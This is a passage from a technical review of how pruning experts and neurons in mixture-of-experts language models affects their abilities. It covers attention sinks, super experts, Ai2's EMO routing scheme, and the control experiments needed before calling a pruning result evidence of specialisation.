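The paper gives the total as 1.35 million neurons in its main text and 2.03 million in an appendix. The larger number matches the model's architecture of 24 layers, each with 60 experts of 1,408 neurons. Either way, 12 neurons are less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

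Those 12 neurons seem to support more than mathematics in Qwen1.5-MoE. The researchers chose them on mathematics, and mathematics performance collapsed while knowledge barely changed. But code performance also fell by more than half, and the model's answers show a more general failure. He and colleagues sorted all 1,319 of its GSM8K outputs by hand. The share with proper step-by-step reasoning fell from 60.0% to 4.2%. In 31.1% of cases, the model repeated the question, sometimes with the names changed, and in 7.5% it wrote nothing. All ten of its correct answers were coincidences in which a number it had copied matched the solution.

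He and colleagues partly attribute the pattern to GSM8K sharing more of its important neurons with MATH than with knowledge tests. They compared the half of the neurons that pruning would keep for each task, so random sets would overlap by 50%. GSM8K's set overlapped with MATH's by 65.3%, with HumanEval's by 59.3% and with MMLU's by 59.7%. Since the overlaps for HumanEval and MMLU are almost equal, they can't explain why zeroing the 12 neurons cut HumanEval from 32.6 to 4.3 but MMLU only from 59.3 to 53.4. A better explanation is that HumanEval requires the model to write a program, while MMLU only requires it to choose between given answers.

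### Massive activations and attention sinks

The 12 neurons have average activations between 7 and 450 times that of the median neuron. In dense language models, a few values in the hidden state can be around ten thousand times larger than typical, and researchers call these massive activations. He and colleagues describe their 12 neurons as a milder version of this phenomenon.

Massive activations matter because of how attention works. For each token, an attention layer spreads weights over that token and the ones before it. Often none of the earlier tokens has useful information, but the weights must still add up to one, so models learn to put the weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first in the text. This token is called an attention sink, and massive activations in its hidden state appear to let later layers treat it as one.

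In Qwen1.5-MoE's middle layers (7 to 17), the first token receives an average of 32–44% of the attention. Zeroing the 12 neurons cut this to 7–18%, a reduction of roughly 70%. The attention it loses must go to other tokens, which mixes irrelevant information into the hidden state.

This would damage long answers far more than short ones, because small disturbances build up over the dozens of tokens in a GSM8K solution, while a multiple-choice question may need only one good prediction. The 12 neurons are therefore better described as supporting stable text generation than as "maths neurons".

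He and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the sink and the errors is only an association. They didn't zero 12 other neurons with similarly large activations for comparison. Zeroing about 4% of the neurons, all of them unimportant for every task, left the sink intact, so not all damage disrupts it. But those neurons don't have the same large activations.

Fisher importance was also likely to find such neurons whatever the task, because the gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, so a neuron with a huge activation tends to get a huge score. Changing the form of the questions would be a useful check. If the damaged model could still pick the right answers to simple arithmetic problems but couldn't write a paragraph about history, the case against "maths neurons" would be much stronger.

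### Super experts

The same confusion can arise with whole experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced massive activations in MoE models to a very small number of experts, mostly in the early layers. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output value is both in the top 0.5% for the model and more than a tenth of the highest value for any expert.

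Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the largest from any other expert is 63.5. When Su and colleagues removed all three, the model's massive activations disappeared, its GSM8K score fell from 89.6 to 42.4, and its MMLU score fell from 77.8 to 56.0. Removing random experts left both scores almost unchanged.

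The effect on DeepSeek-R1, where they removed ten super experts, was even greater.

| Test | Full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.33 | 0.00 | 77.67 |
| MATH-500 | 97.60 | 4.00 | 98.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.44 | 0.00 | 62.37 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.50 | 5.05 | 72.63 |
| Perplexity on WikiText2 (lower is better) | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text. A value of 5.18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. So the damaged DeepSeek-R1 can still predict existing text reasonably well, but it can hardly answer questions. Its GPQA score is well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers are unusable.

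Nothing suggests that super experts specialise in mathematics, although Su and colleagues stress the effect of removing them on mathematical reasoning. The same experts stand out on web text, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems and code, and they stay the same after fine-tuning. Su and colleagues conclude that removing them makes attention sinks collapse, which would affect any task with a long answer.

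Super experts complicate some of the evidence from expert pruning. A specialist for any subject needs them, so finding them in both the mathematics set and the code set doesn't show whether the two subjects share skills. They can also be easy to miss, as in Ali and colleagues' test of deletion by frequency, because their extreme outputs occur on very few tokens.

Super experts may also make random deletion look worse than it should. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 8.33 on AIME 2024 when they kept a random half of its routed experts. If all ten super experts are routed experts, this would remove about five of them. Much of the collapse might come from losing those five rather than from losing mathematical ability. A fairer control would keep the super experts and choose the rest at random.

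This problem may be smaller in some newer models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS has a learned term in its attention layers that absorbs spare attention weight, so the model depends less on a sink token. LongCat-Flash has an extra training objective that suppresses both sinks and massive activations. The translation specialists that Martin and colleagues cut from GPT-OSS-20B may therefore be less prone to this collapse than those from Qwen3-30B-A3B, though nobody seems to have tested this.

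### Are neurons the right unit?

He and colleagues argue that capabilities are spread across experts but concentrated in a small share of the neurons, so deleting whole experts throws away important neurons along with useless ones. They tested this on Qwen1.5-MoE by keeping either half of the experts or half of the neurons in every expert. In both cases they chose what to keep by Fisher importance, using calibration text matched to the test.

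| Test | Full model | Half of the experts | Half of each expert's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.3 | 37.9 | 50.3 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 60.7 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 32.6 | 12.9 | 21.2 |
| MBPP | 24.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 35.9 | 18.0 | 35.0 |
| BBH | 30.7 | 24.1 | 28.2 |

Neuron pruning is better here, but not everywhere. When the researchers calibrated only on GSM8K, HumanEval scores were 5.5 with half of the neurons and 7.3 with half of the experts. On larger models, neuron pruning had only a small lead in average scores, with 63.5 against 60.6 for expert pruning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 75.8 against 75.2 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Both kinds of pruning also beat the full models, which averaged 51.3 and 70.8, so the test conditions must have lowered the full models' scores.

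The importance score and the calibration text can matter more than whether the method removes neurons or whole experts. Zhou and colleagues used Fisher pruning, calibrated on GSM8K, to remove neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B. At 50% retention, the pruned model averaged 29.3 on their eleven tests, less than half of what REAP achieved by deleting whole experts.

Even if pruning neurons consistently worked better than pruning whole experts, that wouldn't prove that capabilities are divided by neuron. Neuron pruning has far more options, because it can keep all of one expert's neurons and few of another's. More options should usually allow a better result at the same retention, even if neurons are not meaningful units. Neuron pruning also leaves the router's choices in the layer unchanged, so it may work better because it avoids the errors that come from replacing experts.

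Zhou and colleagues' overlap results are better evidence that experts have an internal structure, because two samples of text yield overlapping sets of neurons within the same expert. It is not yet clear whether neuron sets predict what a model will lose more accurately than whole experts do, or are only finer. A test could delete a subject's exclusive neurons from one copy of a model and an equal number of parameters in whole experts from another, then compare the two copies on every subject. If neuron sets are more accurate, deleting them should do more damage to the target subject and less to the others than deleting whole experts does.

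Neurons may also be too small a unit, since one feature can be spread over many of them. Suppose two neurons have output columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). On mathematical text, their activations are 1 and 1, so they output (1, 1). On legal text, their activations are 1 and −1, so they output (1, −1). These outputs are at right angles, so later layers can easily distinguish the two subjects, but deleting the second neuron would make the outputs identical. RAMP squares the activations, so it gives both neurons the same score for both subjects and would find no specialisation.

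Sparse autoencoders, which Lasy and colleagues used to study routing, are designed to find features of this kind as directions across many neurons. If such directions are the real units, some of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues found to be shared between subjects may take part in separate features. Neurons are still more convenient for compression, because deleting one shrinks the expert's weight matrices, while removing a direction that runs across hundreds of neurons leaves every neuron in place.

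## Training models so that parts can be used alone

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and for spreading tokens over its experts. It doesn't reward keeping mathematics in one set of experts, so researchers unsurprisingly find experts that handle a mix of subjects and specialize only partly. A different training objective might produce a model that divides more cleanly. If it did so with little loss in performance, the poor divisibility of ordinary models would result from how people train them, rather than from a limit on how language models can work.

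EMO, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in May 2026, is a direct test of this idea. Wang and colleagues trained it alongside an ordinary model with the same architecture and data.

### How EMO works

EMO's training adds the rule that all tokens in a document must share a limited pool of experts. A document usually stays on one subject, so its boundaries roughly indicate which tokens belong together, without anyone having to label the text.

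The router first gives each token a probability for every routed expert, as usual. The layer then averages these probabilities over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{P} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of probabilities for token t, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the document's pool. Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the layer rescales the rest:

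$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{P}$$

Each token runs the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities, which also serve as the gating weights.

Suppose a layer has five experts and runs two per token, and a two-token document gets a pool of three.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
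| First token | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 3. Under the rule, the second token runs experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.47 and 0.31, instead of experts 5 and 1. Experts 1 and 3 learn from the token, and expert 5 learns nothing from this document. A small pool has too few experts for one to specialize in commas and another in prepositions, so together they have to handle every kind of token in the document.

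Wang and colleagues first fixed the pool at 32 experts. The model scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 with all of them, because it had adapted to one pool size. They then trained a model with the pool size d drawn at random for each document, from k to the full number of routed experts, and its score rose steadily from 33.7 with eight experts to 38.1 with all of them. They also say the shared expert improves performance, but their figures only partly support this. With the fixed pool, adding a shared expert raised the full model's score by 1.7 points but slightly lowered the score of every smaller subset.

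The pool rule conflicts with load balancing if the balancing covers only a few documents. With three documents in a batch and pools of 20 experts, at least 67 of 127 routed experts receive no tokens, and the balancing loss pushes the router to break up the pools. Wang and colleagues therefore count expert use across all the GPUs that train in parallel, because training was unstable when they balanced locally. The conflict also occurs outside EMO. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) cites measurements on 20 MoE models in which more consistent routing within a stretch of text came with less even expert use.

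The average over a document includes tokens that a model writing new text has not yet produced, but this seems to matter little in practice. In the trained model, a separate group of experts handles the first token of each document, and the routing often keeps the same pattern from the second token to the end.

### EMO against an ordinary model

Both models have 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token. Each MoE layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero, a phase called annealing.

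| Test, all experts available | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, with up to ten options) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is slightly behind the ordinary model on four of the five rows, although Wang and colleagues say it matches that model. The GSM8K gap alone could be luck, since 1.9 points on 1,319 problems is only about one and a half standard errors. But a second pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens, differed in the same direction on the same four rows, so EMO probably does perform slightly worse.

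To test subsets of experts, the researchers sorted the MMLU questions into 16 subjects and the MMLU-Pro questions into 13. For each subject, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a set of sample questions, kept the top ones in each layer, and tested the model on other questions from the subject. EMO lost about 1 point on average with 25% of the experts kept and about 3 points with 12.5%, while the ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points. The table gives EMO's scores before and after fine-tuning on the sample questions.

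| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, tuned | MMLU-Pro, tuned | GSM8K, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 41.7 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 40.1 | 17.5 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 37.3 | 15.6 | 23.3 |

These are weak models, so a few points matter more than they would for a strong one. On MMLU, the full EMO scores 17.8 points above guessing. With 16 experts it scores 14.9 points above, keeping 84% of that margin. A 15-point loss would leave the ordinary model at about 27, barely above guessing.

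The difference is also large on GSM8K. *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that the ordinary model scored 4.9 with half of its experts, while EMO scored 12.2 with an eighth. Fine-tuning did not fix the ordinary model's small subsets, so the problem is more than instability that a little training can correct. In one published example, the ordinary model with eight experts answered a question about hours of sleep by repeating "2005". With 32 experts it wrote readable sentences but subtracted the wrong number, while EMO solved the problem with eight.

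Random subsets of EMO's experts quickly fell to chance as they shrank, so it matters which experts remain, and training had not simply made the model robust to losing any of them. The method of choosing experts matters much less, since EMO did about equally well when Wang and colleagues used EASY-EP instead of average routing probability. EASY-EP helped the ordinary model when they kept many experts, but that model's scores still fell sharply as the subsets shrank.

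A single example was enough to choose a good subset of EMO's experts, and on GSM8K, using fewer examples improved the results. However, each example contains several problems: an MMLU prompt has five solved questions before the one to answer, and a GSM8K prompt has eight. Prompts with solved questions sometimes led to better subsets than prompts without them, even when the test prompts had none.

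In the 130-billion-token experiments, EMO subsets of 32 and 8 experts also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. The exception was MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects, where the subsets did worse. Wang and colleagues exclude this category from their averages. That is reasonable for a test of single-subject use, but the failure suggests that a small subset of EMO can't cover many subjects at once.

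### What the expert groups correspond to

Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI tool, labeled each cluster. EMO's clusters had labels such as health, US politics, news reporting, and film and music, while the ordinary model's included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In one example, a document about health, almost every token falls in EMO's health cluster, while the ordinary model's cluster with the most tokens from the document is possessives and definite articles.

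EMO's training forces the tokens in a document to use the same pool of experts, so they would be expected to cluster together. The training rule doesn't require any two documents to share a pool, so it is more informative that different documents on the same subject share a cluster. But these documents may also share a style, as news reports do, and a group of experts for health may have learned the style of health websites along with the medicine.

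A larger comparison used 20 million web documents in 24 categories. The researchers averaged the routing probabilities for each category and compared the averages using cosine similarity. Most pairs of categories had a similarity above 0.6 in the ordinary model, while similarities in EMO were below 0.4. The categories were most distinct in the later layers and differed little in the early layers of both models. In DeepSeek-R1, different subjects also shared more experts in the early layers, so keeping the same number of experts in every layer may not be the best way to cut a specialist from EMO either.

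The published tests show only that the physics experts are sufficient to answer physics questions. They do not measure how well the physics experts alone answer questions about law, or whether deleting them from the full model harms physics more than other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts for gambling or adult content in a children's app, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge. The missing tests are needed to tell whether this would work, since other experts might hold the same knowledge.

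In a small test, they fine-tuned a 32-expert subset by itself and then returned it to the full model in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but not to the level of the subset alone.

### An outside test

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, converted the released EMO and its ordinary counterpart into dense models. In each layer, they kept seven routed experts plus the shared one and joined them into a single feed-forward network that runs for every token, with no router. Before any further training, the dense model made from EMO had a perplexity of 156 on encyclopedia text, compared with 13,549 for the one made from the ordinary model. After each dense model had trained on the outputs of its original, the EMO version had a perplexity of 19.76 and an average accuracy of 39.28% on five multiple-choice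 tests, compared with 31.13 and 35.67% for the other.

The result confirms that EMO is easier to cut down, but it provides little evidence about subjects, because Kim and colleagues chose the experts using general encyclopedia text and both dense models scored near chance on MMLU. EMO had also been trained under similar conditions. When training randomly drew the smallest pool, every token in a document used the same experts, much as every token uses the same parameters in a dense model.

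### Why did DeepSeek-R1 survive?

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary MoE models do not support using small subsets of their experts. Dong and colleagues, whose study differs from Wang's in almost every respect, found that DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly all of its average score in their tests with half of its experts, even though it was not trained the way EMO was.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | EMO's ordinary counterpart |
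|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 14 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 1 billion |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 127 |
| Training | Pretraining, then training to reason | Pretraining on about 1 trillion tokens |
| Text for choosing experts | Problems with the model's own solutions | Test-style prompts with solved examples |
| Tests | Mostly answers after long reasoning | Mostly multiple choice without reasoning |
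| Change at 50% retention | −0.65 on average | −9.0 on GSM8K |
| Change at 25% retention | −22.0 on average | About −10 on average |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing models that kept different shares of their experts. With 25% of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 also lost a lot of performance, and it did well only on some tests. But the share kept doesn't explain the whole difference, because with half of its experts, the smaller model lost nearly two thirds of its GSM8K score, while DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing on AIME 2024.

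The way experts were chosen explains some of the rest. When DeepSeek-R1 kept only 25% of its experts, it did far worse with those chosen by summed gating weight than with those chosen by EASY-EP. Summed gating weight is close to the simpler ranking in the EMO study, but the ordinary model in that study also degraded sharply with EASY-EP. The calibration text may have contributed, because the prompts contained worked examples from the benchmarks rather than the model's own solutions.

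Keeping half of DeepSeek-R1's routed experts leaves 128 per layer, about as many as the smaller model in the EMO study started with. Qwen3-30B-A3B is evidence that a model does not need that many. It has about as many experts per layer as the EMO model and is only about twice as large, yet it retained 87% of its MATH-500 score without further training when Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept a quarter of its experts.

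So at least one ordinary model of moderate size can do mathematics with a quarter of its experts. Longer training, training to reason, better selection of experts or greater skill could explain why it tolerates pruning better than the model in the EMO study. Skill could matter because a model that solves 14% of school-level problems may be barely able to solve those, so slight damage turns many right answers into wrong ones. There is more room for error in a model that solves 96% of harder problems.

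These differences all vary together, so the two studies can't show which matters most. They also can't show whether EMO's advantage would persist in a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, since the largest EMO has 14 billion parameters. Researchers could make progress by applying one selection method and one set of tests to ordinary models of several sizes, and to checkpoints from different stages of their training. For now, the claim that ordinary models break at 25% retention is better supported for the model that Wang and colleagues trained than for ordinary models in general.

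A model can also survive losing experts without being modular. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which researchers disabled groups of experts in an ordinary 128-expert model. The experts with the most routing mass were redundant, and groups that looked specific to one capability were mostly entangled with other capabilities. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a subject's neurons are spread over mixed experts in ordinary models.

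### Making an ordinary model divisible afterwards

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model after its 1 trillion tokens of pretraining and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU, pool rule throughout | MMLU, pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
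| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late version lost 3.5 points at 25% retention and 6.9 at 12.5%. These losses are larger than EMO's but much smaller than the average losses of about 10 and 15 points without the rule. An ordinary model's arrangement is evidently not fixed once pretraining ends. Its experts may already have had some grouping by subject that the router didn't use, or the extra training may have moved abilities from one expert to another. Comparing the experts' weights before and after the extra training would help to distinguish these explanations. If the routing had changed but the weights barely had, the grouping was probably there already.

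### Deciding the divisions in advance

Developers can also choose what each expert specializes in. DEMix (2021) gives each labelled domain of text its own expert in every layer, so developers can remove a domain by deleting its experts. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) trains copies of one dense model separately on subjects such as mathematics and code. It then makes their feed-forward networks the experts of one MoE model, averages the remaining weights and trains the whole model further. FlexOlmo (2025) lets the owners of private datasets each train an expert on their own data, and users can include or leave out any of these experts without more training.

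These methods differ in how much deleting an expert is guaranteed to remove. If only one expert trained on a dataset, as in FlexOlmo, deleting that expert removes what the model learned from the dataset. In Branch-Train-MiX, the model may keep some of the mathematics after its mathematics expert is deleted, because of the averaged weights and the joint training. EMO offers no such guarantee, because nobody decides beforehand which experts will learn a subject, and the attention layers and the shared expert learn from every document.

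EMO needs no labels. Wang and colleagues object that labels for a whole pretraining corpus are expensive and often ambiguous, and that a new subject has no obvious expert in a model with fixed divisions. They also argue that fixed domains limit a model's overall performance, but they didn't test this, since they didn't train a Branch-Train-MiX or FlexOlmo model on the same data. Ai2 has also continued to work on separate training. In its *Train separately, merge together*, developers train experts for different domains after pretraining, merge them into one MoE model and can later upgrade one without affecting the others.

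ModuleFormer (2023) has the same aim as EMO and also needs no labels. Its training objective maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts, which measures how much a token reveals about the expert it will use:

$$I(E;X) = H(E) - H(E \mid X)$$

H(E) is the uncertainty about which expert runs, averaged over all text, and it is highest when the model uses its experts equally. H(E | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the token is known, and it is lowest when the router puts all its probability on one expert for each token. With four experts and both conditions met, the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum.

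The weakness is that dividing tokens by grammar can score as well as dividing them by subject. A router that sends nouns, verbs, prepositions and punctuation to separate experts would also reach 2 bits if the four kinds were equally common, but every document would still need all four experts. EMO avoids this by requiring a document's tokens to use the same pool of experts.

When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard MoE model and degraded substantially at retention below 40%. They say this is consistent with the original results, which compared ModuleFormer only with dense models. Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, so their reproduction is not ideal evidence, but ModuleFormer's objective gives good reason to expect the result.

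### Training for removal

Some newer methods aim to remove a capability rather than use it alone. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete before releasing a model. The method adds new experts, controls which parameters learn from hazardous text and trains the router to treat that text differently. Deleting the experts barely changes the model's general capability. However, to match the strongest methods for erasing knowledge from existing weights, the base model also needed a light round of one such method afterward. This suggests the deleted experts did not hold all of the knowledge.

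*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) directs the updates from each labelled dataset into a separate module during pretraining. It uses a stricter standard for judging removal, comparing the model left after removal with one that never trained on the data in question. This requires a separate training run for each capability. The same comparison would be valuable for EMO, because if EMO without its health experts still answered medical questions better than a model trained without medical text, some of its medical knowledge would have to be in the remaining parts of the model.

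## When a pruning result supports a claim of specialisation

A pruning result alone does not establish where a capability is. Researchers often conclude that a capability is in the kept experts because the specialist works, or that it was in the deleted experts because removing them breaks a task. Either conclusion may be right, but it needs support from control experiments, most of which take little compute compared with training the model.

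### A working specialist

If a model pruned for mathematics can still do mathematics, this shows only that the experts it kept are sufficient when combined with the unpruned parts of the model. The deleted experts might have been sufficient too. DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its AIME 2024 score with only the half of its experts chosen for science, so the half chosen for mathematics isn't the only one that can do a good deal of mathematics.

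A task can have a huge number of sufficient expert sets. Suppose that each of a model's 48 MoE layers has one pair of interchangeable experts, and that a task needs one expert from every pair. The task then has 2⁴⁸ minimal sufficient sets, or about 280 trillion. A pruning method returns one of these sets, and slightly different calibration text might lead it to another. An expert's presence in the returned set therefore doesn't show that the task needs that expert.

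Researchers can test a claim of specialisation by looking for other sets of experts that preserve the ability. If pruning keeps half the experts, they can run the model with only the deleted half on the same problems. If it does nearly as well, either the model holds the ability twice or the ability depends mostly on parts that pruning leaves alone. Researchers can also repeat the search with different scores and text. Experts kept in every search are more likely to be ones the task needs.

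The contribution of the always-active parts, such as attention and shared experts, is harder to measure. Replacing the right specialists with a random set of experts doesn't isolate that contribution, because the wrong experts can also do harm. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the always-active parts can do little on their own.

### Fragile tasks

Some tasks fail after almost any damage. Dong and colleagues kept a random half of the experts in two models, with these results.

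| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1, full | DeepSeek-R1, random half | DeepSeek-V3-0324, full | DeepSeek-V3-0324, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.08 | 8.33 | 55.73 | 1.33 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.32 | 20.96 | 48.50 | 11.38 |
| USMLE | 92.66 | 57.66 | 87.51 | 53.50 |
| FinanceIQ | 82.10 | 0.00 | 64.22 | 53.66 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 89% of its AIME score but only 38% of its medical exam score, although nobody chose the deleted experts for their role in mathematics. The gap is more likely due to long derivations breaking more easily than multiple-choice answers, though the scores alone could suggest that the deletion hit the mathematics experts. The zero on FinanceIQ is below what guessing should give, so it probably reflects unusable answers.

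Some components are necessary for many different tasks. In Qwen1.5-MoE, He and colleagues found a set of neurons, making up 4.88% of the parameters, that pruning would keep for all eight of their tests. Without these neurons, the model's average on knowledge tests fell from 59.8 to 1.7, and its scores on code and mathematics fell to zero. Testing only mathematics would correctly show that mathematics needs these neurons, but not whether they are specialised for it.

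A fair comparison between subjects requires tests of the same length and format. If deleting experts ruins both long mathematical solutions and short sums but leaves long history explanations intact, that is much better evidence of a mathematical role than a drop in a single mathematics score.

### A 10-point fall

Suppose a model scores 80 on a mathematics test and 75 on a law test. Researchers delete the 16 experts per layer that seem most specific to mathematics, and the scores fall to 70 and 73. The deletion looks selective, because mathematics lost 10 points and law only 2. The researchers then try many random sets of 16 experts per layer instead, and the scores average 71 and 74.

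| Deletion | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 |
| 16 "mathematics" experts per layer | 70 | 73 |
| 16 random experts per layer, average | 71 | 74 |

Random deletion costs 9 points in mathematics, so the chosen experts account for only one point more. They also cost one extra point in law. If Δ is the fall in a score, the damage that is specific to mathematics is

$$D = (\Delta^{\text{chosen}}_{\text{maths}} - \Delta^{\text{random}}_{\text{maths}}) - (\Delta^{\text{chosen}}_{\text{law}} - \Delta^{\text{random}}_{\text{law}})$$

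which comes to (10 − 9) − (2 − 1) = 0. Mathematics is simply the more fragile test. If random deletion had cost one point in each subject, D would be 8, and the same 10-point fall would be good evidence of specialisation.

This comparison needs more than one random set. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, removing it would do more damage than removing any of n random sets with probability 1/(n + 1). That is one in six with five random sets and one in twenty with 19. Fewer are enough if the random results are close together and the chosen set's result is far outside their range.

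*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the 2026 study that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, has a control of this kind. The researchers added eight biology experts to each layer of the model Intern-S2. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons. Deleting the added experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9% (±0.9 points over five draws). The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about 82% either way. Deleting the added experts therefore lowered the hazardous biology score by 14.6 points more than deleting random ones, with almost no difference in general knowledge.

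Even this control could be stricter. On biology text, the added experts in the three models studied receive 65–76% of the routing weight, far more than eight random experts out of 256 would. A closer match would be to delete original experts that receive as much routing weight on such text. In an ordinary model, the random sets should also contain the same number of experts from each layer as the chosen set and exclude the super experts that keep attention stable.

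### Small tests and familiar text

Noise alone can produce a 10-point drop on a small benchmark. With one attempt per problem and scores near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 13 points on 30 problems and 2.2 points on 1,000. Repeated attempts reduce the random variation on each problem, but the test still covers only 30 problems. Comparing the original and pruned models problem by problem also reduces noise, because some problems are hard for both.

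Choosing and testing experts on similar data is also risky, because the chosen experts may be specialised for the dataset's style or format rather than its subject. The best remedy is to test them on another source that covers the same subject in a different form.

Martin and colleagues handled both problems fairly well in their translation study. They compared their many settings on a fixed set of 128 sentences, averaging five runs, and then tested selected models on all 1,012 sentences. They addressed the second problem by testing on new languages and other kinds of text.

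### Replacing an output with zero

Setting an expert's output to zero can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose an expert always adds between 4.8 and 5.2 in some direction, averaging 5, and later layers have adapted to a value near 5. Zeroing the expert shifts their input by about 5, while replacing its output with the average shifts it by at most 0.2. If the model fails the task with zero but still performs it well with the average, the task depends on the constant and only a little on how the output varies from token to token.

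The 12-neuron deletion experiment in Qwen1.5-MoE would be worth repeating with the neurons held at their average values instead of deleted. The first token may need its own average, because an attention sink usually forms there. If the model could still do mathematics, those neurons are very unlikely to be where it does its calculations.

Replacing an expert's output with its average can also mislead. If an expert outputs 5 on half its tokens and −5 on the others, its average is zero, a value that later layers never normally receive from it. Researchers can instead insert the output that the expert produced on some other text. That value is realistic by itself, but it may not fit with the output of the rest of the layer.

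Substitution keeps the layer's original routing, whereas deletion sends the expert's tokens to a replacement expert. An effect that appears under both methods probably comes from losing what the expert computed. If the effect appears only under deletion, the replacement expert may be causing it.

### Compensation

A deletion can also have too little effect because other parts of the model compensate. Researchers who study dense transformers call this self-repair. In an MoE model, the replacement expert may do the same work as the deleted one, or a later layer may correct the hidden state.

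Suppose the model needs a signal of strength 6 to give the right answer. Expert A supplies 4 in layer 10, and an expert in layer 14 adds whatever is missing, which is normally 2. Without expert A, the later expert adds all 6 and the answer doesn't change. A deletion test would therefore show no effect from removing expert A, although it normally supplies two thirds of the signal.

To detect this, researchers can record what layer 14 adds in the full model and hold it at that value while they delete expert A. The signal then falls from 6 to 2. They can also delete both experts together. They should run either test before any recovery tuning, because tuning gives the remaining parts more scope to compensate.

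Knowing that a model works without expert A is enough if the goal is a smaller model, but understanding the original model also requires knowing how much expert A normally does.

### Lesions in computers and brains

Neuroscientists have faced these problems for much longer, because they often learn what a brain region does by studying people in whom it is damaged. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, imagines a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that have trouble only with video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that video output needs the card. After similar work on hard disks and USB ports, she knows which parts are necessary for each function, but still can't explain how the computer works.

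In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on a simulation of a real chip, the 6507, which is nearly identical to the MOS 6502. Engineers had photographed the 6507 and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors of one type connect, so the simulation could run old video games and track every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games as three behaviours, disabled transistors one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one game.

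Removing a transistor from a processor may stop Donkey Kong from running while other games still work. It would be a mistake to call it a transistor for Donkey Kong, because it does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other games may happen not to depend on. Likewise, if deleting an expert harms one of three benchmarks, the result shows that the benchmarks differ in how they depend on the expert, but not what the expert is for. Adding benchmarks helps, particularly ones that might share a simple operation with the affected task.

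### Finding a fact and changing it

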